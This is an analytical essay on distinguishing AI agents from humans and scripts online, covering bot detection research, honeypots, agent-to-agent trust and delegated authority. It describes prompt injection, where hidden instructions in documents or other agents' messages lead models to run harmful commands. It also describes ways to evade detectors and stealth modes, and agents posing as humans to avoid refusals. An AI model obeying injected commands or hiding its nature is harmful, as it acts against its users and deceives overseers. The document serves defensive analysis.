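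In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) reached 100% accuracy with behaviour alone. They sent six agents through seven test pages, 30 times each, and asked 30 people to do the same. One page had a button that appeared only when the mouse hovered over a panel, and another delayed its confirmation message. Without behaviour, accuracy was 86% from the timing of requests, 82% from HTTP headers and 77% from TLS.

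Parts of this experiment made classification easier. Four of the six agents skipped the last page in every run, and the behavioural measurements included which pages a visitor had opened. The 30 people all used the researchers' laptop, which protected their privacy but gave them much the same network fingerprint, so a classifier could learn to recognise the laptop instead of the people.

Cloudflare began offering its customers a commercial system of this type, Precursor, on 13 July 2026, according to Cloudflare's *Precursor introduces session-based bot detection* (2026). Elmore and Wolters, in *Introducing Precursor*, explain how it works:

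1. Cloudflare adds JavaScript code to a customer's pages as they pass through its network.
2. The code records mouse movements, the rhythm of typing (but not which keys the visitor presses), and whether the page is visible. It sends this data to Cloudflare at regular intervals.
3. Cloudflare's servers check whether the records fit together. For example, typing should occur only while a text field is selected.
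4. The results adjust the visitor's bot score throughout the visit, so a client can't wipe its record by reloading the page.

Elmore and Wolters point out that a person moves the mouse in arcs, because the wrist pivots, and that the hand always trembles slightly. Automated pointers tend to follow straight lines or mathematically perfect curves. Elmore and Wolters give no error rates, but the method should be harder to fool than a single check, because a bot has to imitate human movement for the whole visit.

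Precursor is meant to separate people from "automated or agentic traffic", which puts scripts and agents in the same group. The job board could use it to identify the typist, but not to distinguish the timed script from an agent.

Cloudflare sorts AI traffic into search bots, training bots and agents acting for a person, according to The Next Web's *The web is now mostly bots*. From 15 September, it planned to block training bots and agents by default on new sites' pages that carry advertisements. It also keeps BotBase, which Lee and Elmore describe as a directory of known bots and agents, including badly behaved ones. The directory is little help in identifying a client that Cloudflare hasn't seen before.

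### One agent and another

A site might also want to know which agent is visiting, for example to block one that keeps placing fake orders. Network evidence is often too coarse for this. In the experiment by Kang and colleagues, Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT had almost identical TLS and HTTP fingerprints, and a classifier that used only one of the two types of fingerprint never labelled Gemini correctly. The three agents' mouse movements and key presses differed enough to tell them apart.

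Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (*Known By Their Actions*, 2026) tried to identify which language model an agent was using. They ran 14 models on Wikipedia and Amazon with the same harness, which is the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its actions. Their classifier identified models from the type and timing of those actions, with F1 scores of up to 0.96. But a classifier trained on one harness did little better than chance on another, so it had learned to recognise a model and harness together.

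Experiments like these start with visitors already known to be agents. If the timed script visited Wang and colleagues' website, their classifier would have to label it as a human or one of the seven agents, because those are its only labels. A high score for telling agents apart is therefore no evidence that the classifier would detect a script.

### Scripts and agents with the same fingerprints

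The job board's harder problem is to tell the bidding agent from the timed script, and network fingerprints help little when both use the same browser. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) sent 12 tools to decoy websites in January and February 2026. Six were agents and six were older programs for downloading pages or controlling browsers. The researchers also visited the sites themselves. They found 21 JA4 fingerprints in all this traffic and numbered them.

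| Client | What chooses the actions | JA4 fingerprints seen |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | A person | 1, 3, 11 |
| Selenium, controlling Chrome | A script | 1, 3, 11 |
| Playwright, controlling Chromium | A script | 1, 3, 11 |
| Claude for Chrome | A language model | 1, 3, 11 |
| Browser Use, on the user's computer | A language model | 1, 3, 11 |

All five clients use Chrome or Chromium, the open-source browser on which Chrome is built. The browser performs the handshake the same way regardless of what decides which page to open. Each client has several fingerprints because the handshake also varies with circumstances, such as whether the browser is resuming an earlier connection. Xu and Li likewise found that scripts and agents using the same tools had identical JA4 and HTTP header fingerprints.

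Agents that run in the cloud are easier to recognise. ChatGPT Agent had a TLS fingerprint that no other tool shared, and its browser always reported 13 processor cores. But these traits come from OpenAI's servers and would be the same if a script controlled the browser.

Fayolle and colleagues then trained a classifier on 1,370 visits by people, agents and browser-controlling scripts:

| Evidence used | Accuracy |
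|---|---|
| Internet address | 59.6% |
| TLS | 45.4% |
| Internet address and TLS | 80.6% |
| Browser properties | 93.1% |
| All of these | 99.3% |

These figures cover scripts, but the scripts weren't disguised. Browsers controlled by standard automation tools set a property called navigator.webdriver, which identifies them as automated. The human visits all came from the researchers' own two computers, so the data included very little of the variety found among real people.

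### Stealth modes that attract attention

Some agents have a stealth mode meant to make them look more like ordinary browsers. Fayolle and colleagues found that these modes often made the agents easier to detect. Browser Use's normal cloud service mostly connected through home internet addresses, and only 2% of its visits came from addresses listed as data centres, compared with 98% in stealth mode. Another agent, Crawl4AI, named made-up websites as its referrers and reported a non-standard value for a browser permission.

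Google's reCAPTCHA v3 let both agents through in normal mode but stopped them in stealth mode. However, Crawl4AI's stealth mode got past a set of Cloudflare protections that had blocked its normal mode.

A disguise is hard to maintain because every false detail has to agree with all the others. Claude for Chrome and OpenClaw, which ran in an ordinary copy of Chrome, passed every defence in the study when they used the model Claude Sonnet 4.5.

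### Three classifiers' mistakes

Xu and Li made the most direct comparison of agents and scripts. They used a copy of an online shop and three tasks: buying two specified Wi-Fi adapters, a USB drive within a budget, and two different wireless mice. The 720 visits came from three groups:

- Twelve people did each task twice, which made 72 visits.
- Three agents made 216 visits. They were Browser Use, an agent that controlled the browser through Playwright MCP, and OpenAI's Codex, which worked from screenshots.
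- Six scripts made 432 visits. Three were ordinary scripts, one imitated a person's mouse and keyboard, and two posed as agents by using Browser Use and Playwright MCP.

One of the ordinary scripts sent requests without opening the pages, so Xu and Li left it out of the classification. They trained four classifiers on two tasks at a time and tested them on the third. For the human visits, they also tested on people who hadn't appeared in the training data.

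| Classifier | Script visits labelled "agent", out of 360 | Agent visits labelled "script", out of 216 |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 47 | 0 |
| Support vector machine | 46 | 0 |
| XGBoost | 0 | 7 |
| Random forest | 0 | 0 |

Average accuracy was 95.8%. Each of the four classifiers recognised all 24 human test visits, so the only confusion was between scripts and agents. This fits the other studies. People are easy to pick out because they move the mouse continuously and behave irregularly, while scripts and agents both act through software.

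Logistic regression mislabelled 47 of 120 script visits (39%) on the task with the wireless mice and made no mistakes on the other two tasks. A board that had tested the classifier only on those two would have expected perfect results.

### Nine script visits for every agent visit

Logistic regression found every agent and mislabelled only 13% of the script visits. As with the board's admission test, that may still be too many if scripts far outnumber agents. If r is the share of agent visits that the classifier labels "agent", f is the share of script visits that it gives the same label, and there are k script visits for every agent visit, then

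share of "agent" labels that are correct = r / (r + kf).

In Xu and Li's test, r was 1, f was 47/360 and k was 360/216, or about 1.7, so about 82% of the "agent" labels were correct. If the job board gets nine script visits for every agent visit, 1,000 visits include 100 from agents, all labelled correctly. But about 118 of the 900 script visits are also labelled "agent", so only 46% of the visits with that label are from agents. With 99 script visits for every agent visit, the share falls to 7%.

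At nine to one, f must be at most about 1.2% for nine in ten "agent" labels to be correct. The true ratio varies from site to site. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* summarises a report by the security company Human Security, which found that traffic from agents grew enormously in 2025 but was still a tiny percentage of the total. Agents should make up a larger share of the traffic on a board made for them, though such a board also gives people a reason to send scripts.

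The same correction applies to the probability for a single visit. Suppose a classifier trained on equal numbers of agents and scripts gives a client an 80% probability of being an agent, or odds of 4 to 1. On a board with nine scripts per agent, the odds become 4 to 9, or a probability of about 31%. A site that set its minimum AgentScore at 80 without this adjustment would be much less strict than intended.

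### Zero errors on five scripts

The random forest avoids the problem if it never mistakes a script for an agent. It made no such mistake in 360 script visits. If those visits were independent samples of the scripts that might visit a website, the true error rate would very probably be below 0.83%, because a higher rate would produce at least one mistake in 360 visits more than 95% of the time.

But the 360 visits came from just five scripts, each of which repeated the same tasks under the same rules. It is closer to the truth to count five samples than 360. If a share q of all scripts could fool the classifier, the chance that none of five randomly chosen scripts would do so is

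(1 − q)⁵.

This stays above 5% until q reaches about 45%. Five successes are therefore compatible with a classifier that nearly half of all scripts could fool.

Even this is generous, because Xu and Li tested the classifier on new tasks and new people but used the same five scripts that had supplied its training examples. They describe their dataset as small and recommend a larger study. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test on agent versions or configurations missing from their training data.

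Lugoloobi and colleagues tested their classifier on unfamiliar agents. They left one of their 14 models out of the training data at a time and measured how well the classifier could tell that the missing model's visits came from something new. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, most models scored above 0.6, and the best result was 0.84. The model that had been easiest to identify when it was in the training data scored below 0.5 on three of the four sets of tasks when it was left out.

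### Looking for language models among attackers

A honeypot is a decoy computer that records attempts to break into it. For *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) set one up at Palisade Research to find out how many attackers were language-model agents. The decoy's responses contain hidden instructions. An ordinary attack script ignores them, but a language model reads them as input and may follow them. A person could follow them too, so the researchers also check how quickly the attacker responds.

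Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* recorded 8,130,731 attacks and eight potential AI agents in about three months. The latest figures on its dashboard, which run to December 2025, show 16,629,593 interactions and 14 potential agents, or roughly one agent per 1.2 million interactions. Three of the 14 also passed the timing check, and Palisade counts these as confirmed.

The counts are probably too low, because a model that ignores the hidden instructions looks like any other attacker. A later study, *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026), notes that agents are getting better at rejecting injected instructions. Its decoys instead require an attacker to do something revealing to get what it wants. For example, an attacker may have to write a record of a software change before it can get passwords, and the wording offers clues about which model wrote it. A decoy can also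 leave a request unanswered to measure how long the agent's harness waits before giving up.

Pasquini and colleagues' method identified the right model out of 15 candidates in at least 90% of cases, and the right harness out of four in 92%. Agents told to give a false name still wrote in a recognisable style. But the method assumes that the attackers are agents, whereas the older honeypot looks for a few language models among millions of scripts.

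It can do so because its attackers gain nothing by posing as language models. But if the job board admitted every client that followed an instruction hidden in its pages, whoever wrote the timed script could find the instruction and add a line of code to follow it.

### Scripts that imitate agents

Most of these detectors were built to catch agents that pass as people. To evade them, an agent has to imitate human movement and typing, including tremors, detours and typos. Kang and colleagues judge that disguising the TLS fingerprint would take the most work, because it means altering the browser's encryption software.

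Imitating an agent with a script is much easier. Browser Use is free and open source, so the script's author can install it and call the functions that the agent uses to click and type. The script then produces the same pointer jumps, gaps between key presses and TLS fingerprint as the agent. Because these details come from the genuine agent software, they have none of the inconsistencies found in the stealth modes. The language model affects only which actions the client takes, their order, and how long it pauses before each one.

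The author can also copy the pauses. In Lugoloobi and colleagues' experiments, timing was the strongest clue to a model's identity, and random delays made their classifier much less accurate. Accuracy largely recovered once they retrained it on visits with similar delays. Retraining works less well for the job board, because it would need examples of visits it knew came from disguised scripts.

A more thorough imitator could record everything a real agent does in one visit and have a script replay the recording a thousand times, paying for the language model only once. Xu and Li acknowledge that a script able to reproduce an agent's signals could get a high score without using a model. The board could make the recording useless by moving a button or rewording a listing, so that the client had to read the page again before continuing. The board would then be testing whether the client could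 read the page, which the script could do by sending it to a language model.

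## When a network needs to know the type, and what it can check instead

Every test of type lets some impostors through or turns some agents away, and most cost honest participants time or money. The job board's owner should know what harm a test would prevent before paying for one. The harms that Xu and colleagues expect from impostors, such as false information, are a reason to verify type only if all of the following are true:

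- Participants treat agents differently from people and scripts.
- A person or script can gain from that treatment by posing as an agent.
- No other check would stop them.

For any harm the owner fears, they can ask whether a real agent run by someone with the same aims as the impostor could also cause it. An agent can post false prices as easily as a human impostor can, so the board needs a check on prices to guard against that harm.

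### Experiments on trust between agents

Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, tried to make agents run a harmful program on the computers they controlled. They tested 18 language models and delivered the command by three routes:

- A user typed it to the agent.
- The agent found it in a document, where the researchers had hidden it.
- A second agent read the document and passed the command on to the agent under test.

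Seventeen models complied with the user, 15 with the document and all 18 with the other agent. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 resisted the document, and Llama 4 resisted both the document and the user. Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy.

These totals are a blunt measure. The researchers made up to 18 attempts on each model by each route, and they counted the model as vulnerable if one attempt worked. If a model gives in on a fraction p of independent attempts, the chance that it gets this label is

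1 − (1 − p)¹⁸.

That is 60% for a model that complies one time in twenty, and 98% for one that complies one time in five, so the totals don't measure how much more often a model obeys another agent. The comparison with the document is based on three models, and the comparison with the user on only one. If the document and the other agent were equally persuasive, three models that differed would still all differ in the same direction by chance one time in four.

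The sender wasn't the only difference between the routes. In the multi-agent version, the agent under test was assigned to carry out the other agent's instructions, and the command arrived without the persuasive text that accompanied it on the other routes. The agent might have obeyed a person in the same role just as readily, but the experiment didn't include one. All the models date from July 2025 or earlier, and there seems to be no direct replication on newer ones.

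El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026), in *The Interlocutor Effect*, isolated the effect of the recipient's identity more carefully. They gave four models from 2024 invented personal records, a policy on releasing them, and one sentence describing who would receive the answer. Across 222 scenarios, the models leaked protected data in 83.3% of answers meant for a person and 94.8% of those meant for an AI agent. Both rates are high because the scenarios were designed to cause leaks. The difference almost disappeared (82.6% and 83.1%) when the models had to answer in JSON, a structured format that agents often use with each other.

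In a follow-up, GPT-4o revealed an average of 4.2 items to an ordinary user, 4.8 to a human software engineer and 5.0 to an agent. The difference between the engineer and the agent could be due to chance. An impostor could therefore do nearly as well by claiming to be an engineer, and a test that excluded non-agents would not prevent that lie. El Yagoubi and colleagues recommend giving models the same privacy instructions for every recipient.

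*AgentLeak* (2026), from the same team, reports privacy violations in 68.8% of messages between agents, compared with 27.2% of final outputs. This difference is harder to attribute to trust, because agents that share a task may pass on details that aren't needed in the final answer.

An AI agent can sometimes benefit from posing as a human. In *PowerBench*, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) gave 24 models requests for help in gaining power or taking it from others, such as winning a promotion at a superior's expense. Each request came in two versions, one from a person and one from a user claiming to be an AI agent. The models refused the agent more often. When they refused only one version of a request, it was the agent's in 71% to 76% of cases. Martorell and colleagues note that this could encourage agents to pose as humans. The size of the effect is uncertain because they switched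 off the models' reasoning and had to change some details of each request along with the requester.

Models seem to treat agents differently, but the direction of the difference depends on the request. In both experiments with a stated identity, a sentence in the prompt was enough to change the models' behaviour.

### Verifying other agents or trusting them less

In the experiment by Lupinacci and colleagues, the agent that passed on the harmful command was a real AI agent that had read a malicious document, so even a perfect test of whether a participant is an AI agent would have admitted it. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026), a survey, describes the same danger in websites, emails and reviews, where hidden instructions can make an agent act against its own user. An attacker can also run an agent and tell it to lie.

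*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) traces the weakness to agents treating each other's messages as trusted analysis, plans or approvals instead of as unverified data. Correcting this protects an agent from hostile agents as well as from impostors. For example, if another participant asks the bidding agent for a customer's file, the agent could refuse unless the customer has approved that recipient for that job. It can apply this rule without knowing whether the recipient is a person or an AI agent.

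Verification could even do harm here. If models become less cautious when they read that the other party is an agent, a verified badge might make them less cautious still. A hostile agent could legitimately get that badge, since it confirms only that the holder is an agent.

Keeping people out of a network does little to protect confidential material, because operators can usually read their agents' logs. A person barred from the network could enroll a genuine agent and read the same material there.

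In an agents-only forum, by contrast, replacing the human typist with a genuine agent would remove the harm, because the only thing wrong with his posts was that a person wrote them.

### The case for checking conduct instead

In *Moving past bots vs. humans*, Cloudflare argues against relying on a visitor's type. Its examples include a chief executive whose browser summarises the news and an enthusiast who automates a purchase of concert tickets when sales open at night. Cloudflare sees no meaningful difference between an assistant booking the tickets and a person booking them by hand. The website's owner needs to know whether the visitor is attacking the site, using more capacity than the visit is worth, or distorting its advertising figures.

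Cloudflare calls the ability to detect automation critical, and three months later it launched Precursor, which separates people from automated traffic. Its position therefore seems to be about what should decide access, not about whether type is useful as evidence.

Reyzelman (2026) writes in *Intent, Not Identity* that the web's new identity layer for agents "won't tell you whether to open the door." Similarly, verifying whether a participant is an AI agent doesn't settle whether the network should let it in.

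Tom Loosemore, a partner at the consultancy Public Digital, wrote the briefing *Know Your Agent* (2026) for the leaders of public services and established businesses. He points out that an agent may work inside its user's own browser or phone app and send the same cookies and account details as the user, so it looks like an ordinary customer to the service. Loosemore therefore wants services to check any evidence an agent offers, and to put limits on important actions that apply even if it offers none. He stresses that this approach is "not a detector".

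### Permissions, limits and confirmation

Delegated authority is permission that one party gives another to act for it, usually with conditions. Suppose the translation firm lets its bidding agent accept leaflet contracts worth up to $500 each until Friday. When the agent tries to accept one, the board could follow Loosemore's scheme:

1. It checks the operator's digital signature on the request.
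2. It checks that the firm's permission covers this exact action, and that the permission is still in force.
3. It applies its own limits, and asks someone at the firm to confirm anything unusual or irreversible.
4. It carries out the action and sends the firm a receipt, which the firm can use to challenge or undo the contract.

If the board also limits the firm to three contracts a day, the firm can commit itself to at most $1,500 a day, whether a hijacked agent, a faulty script or a thief accepts the contracts. Verifying that the client is an agent doesn't limit how much the firm can commit.

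Loosemore's diagram shows unsigned requests being rejected, but that rule can only work on a channel reserved for declared agents. If an agent uses a customer's ordinary login, the service has to rely on limits, confirmation and ways to undo the action. Loosemore advises treating a valid login as evidence of control over the account, not as proof that a human acted.

Payment companies have gone furthest with delegated authority. Visa has its Trusted Agent Protocol, and Lohe and Allen describe a similar Mastercard scheme, Agent Pay, in *Securing agentic commerce*. Loosemore thinks such schemes show how a signed instruction, a restricted means of payment and a proper record might work together, but he doesn't know whether the approach will work for benefits, health or housing. A spending cap limits the loss from a mistaken payment, but there is no obvious equivalent for limiting the harm from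 a wrongly cancelled medical appointment.

Confirmation protects the firm only if a person answers, so the participant's type still matters at this step. An agent that controls the browser may be able to click "yes" itself. The board could send the question to an employee's phone, but an agent may have access to the phone as well. The board needs evidence that a human is present when the answer is given, and a test for agents can't supply it.

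Some problems can occur even when all of these controls work. Loosemore reports that objections to property-tax valuations in one Dutch municipality rose by 400% after a company launched an AI service for filing them. Even if each objection were properly authorised and within every limit, the municipality would still have five times as many to answer.

### Limiting requests without identifying anyone

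A site can limit each client's requests only if it can recognise the client. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) explains that agents make this harder because many users of an AI platform share the same software and a small range of internet addresses. A site that blocks one abuser may block everyone else on the platform. The site could require every user to log in, but then it would learn who they were.

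An existing standard, Privacy Pass, lets a site limit requests without learning who sends them. Suppose an AI platform allows each user 100 tokens an hour:

1. The user's software picks a random number, k, and disguises it mathematically.
2. An issuer signs the disguised number without seeing k.
3. The software removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature, σ, on k. The token is the pair (k, σ).
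4. The software sends one token with each request. The site accepts it if σ is valid and the site hasn't seen k before.

Neither the site nor the issuer can tell from the token which user received it. But tokens stay valid after the platform hands them out. If the site catches an abuser on the first request, it can refuse that request but can't cancel the abuser's other 99 tokens. Tokens also add about half a kilobyte of traffic to each request.

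Anonymous Credit Tokens, a newer design, replace the stack of tokens with one credential that contains a counter. The client proves that the counter is above zero without revealing its value, and the site returns a fresh credential with a lower count. The site could refuse to reissue the credential to a client that misbehaves. A related design, Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials, lets a client make several requests at once, up to a fixed number. In the versions Cloudflare described, the issuer and the site need the same secret key, so a credential issued by Cloudflare would work only on sites that use Cloudflare.

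These schemes limit each account, but one person may have several. An abuser with 50 accounts at the platform gets 5,000 tokens an hour, which is Douceur's Sybil attack. Cloudflare expects platforms to prevent this because an issuer could stop trusting a careless platform.

In its April 2026 article, Cloudflare describes the underlying conflict as a trilemma in which access control can be decentralised, anonymous or accountable, but only two of these at once. A blocked anonymous client can return under a new account. Requiring a login makes the client accountable but reveals its activity to a third party. Cloudflare still hopes to build a system that is open, private and accountable, but admits that it doesn't yet fully know how.

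### Human posts in research on agents

Suppose a human typist posts twice a day on an agents-only forum. He is polite, uses his own account and stays far below the request limit. Checks on authority and conduct give the forum no reason to remove him, but his posts mislead anyone who came to see what agents write.

For a researcher, the damage can be calculated. Let a be the share of agents' posts that show some behaviour, b the share of human posts that show it, and h the share of all posts that humans wrote. A researcher who takes every post for an agent's will measure

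(1 − h)a + hb.

If 1% of agents' posts and 20% of human posts express hostility to humanity, and humans wrote 5% of the posts, a researcher who counts every post as an agent's will measure 1.95%, almost twice the true figure for agents. The behaviour most likely to make the news is also where this error is worst, because it is rare among agents and tempting for people to fake.

Researchers can avoid the problem by running every agent themselves on a closed network, but then they learn nothing about how agents behave among strangers. Wilson and colleagues instead put thirteen of their own agents on Moltbook. They knew those thirteen were AI agents, but they didn't know who was replying to them.

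Autonomy matters as much as model participation in such research because, as on Moltbook, an owner can decide in advance what an agent posts.

### Privacy and misjudged people

Flanagan lists several reasons to identify an agent, including settling who is liable for a mistake, serving the agent more efficiently and protecting businesses that depend on people seeing advertisements. Each purpose requires different information, and some may not require identification. For example, a service can confirm that an agent has permission to act without learning who granted that permission.

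Even the label "agent" can reveal something about the user. Flanagan gives the example of a person who uses an agent because a disability makes websites hard to navigate. On a site where few customers use agents, the label would hint at the disability. An agent's instructions can reveal much more. Visits to several airlines' websites suggest that someone is planning a trip. An instruction to find a flight that suits a medical condition and gets the user to a job interview without their employer finding out reveals the user's health, plans and worries.

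Checks for automation also flag some people by mistake. Cloudflare's examples include visually impaired people who use screen readers and employees whose companies route their traffic through a proxy. In its account of anonymous credentials, Cloudflare also reports that phone users have particular trouble with CAPTCHAs, that sites are more likely to block people who use a VPN (a service that hides their internet address), and that a browser's reading mode can alter its fingerprint enough to stop a page from loading. A check that wrongly flags 1% of human visits would flag 10,000 in a million, and groups like these would make up a disproportionate share of them.

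On an agents-only board, an error of this kind shuts out an agent and its operator instead of a person trying to reach a public service. That is usually less serious, but it also affects some operators more than others, since time limits and reading tests are hardest on those with slow or small models.

Anonymous credentials could exclude people too. Cloudflare warns that a system built to prove "I solved a challenge" could later require proof of an approved device or an account with Apple or Google. As a safeguard, it proposes that anyone should be able to build their own device and browser, use any operating system, and still access the web. A board that accepted only agents on attested hardware would violate an equivalent rule, because a hobbyist running an open model on an old computer couldn't join.

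### Laws that make AI declare itself

Disclosure laws deal mainly with AI that people might mistake for a human. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. California's bot disclosure law, in force since 2019, forbids using an automated account to deceive someone about its artificial identity in order to make a sale or influence a vote. An operator can comply by clearly disclosing that the account is a bot. The law's definition of a bot covers scripts as well as agents.

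Neither law requires a participant to prove that it is an agent, or the typist to admit that he is a person. He might still break a contract if he had promised a customer machine translation. Both laws concern what people are told, so they don't apply to an agent that hides its nature from another model to avoid a refusal. Martorell and colleagues describe this incentive to hide.

Article 50 also requires providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect. Such a mark in a bid would be evidence that a model had produced the text. But the copyist's bids could also contain the mark, and a script could store one marked bid and keep sending it for years.

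### Which property each use needs

The table lists common uses, the property that matters most for each, and a problem that would remain after checking it. An operator may need more than one check.

| Use | Property needed | Suitable checks | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents-only forum | Model participation; also autonomy, if the forum presents posts as the agents' own ideas | Repeated reading tests; attested code for prominent accounts | Owners can write an agent's opinions in advance |
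| Programming interface for agents | Conduct; model participation only if agents get something that scripts should not | Request limits for each account or anonymous credential | One abuser can open many accounts |
| Payments | Authority | Signed permission, a spending cap and confirmation by the account holder | A hijacked agent can spend up to the cap |
| Task delegation | Authority and conduct | Permission for each action; inspection of finished work | A person may do work that the customer expected from an agent |
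| Research on agents | Autonomy for studies of spontaneous behaviour; model participation for studies of generated text | Agents that the researchers run; logs from other operators | On an open network, strangers of unknown type can influence the agents |
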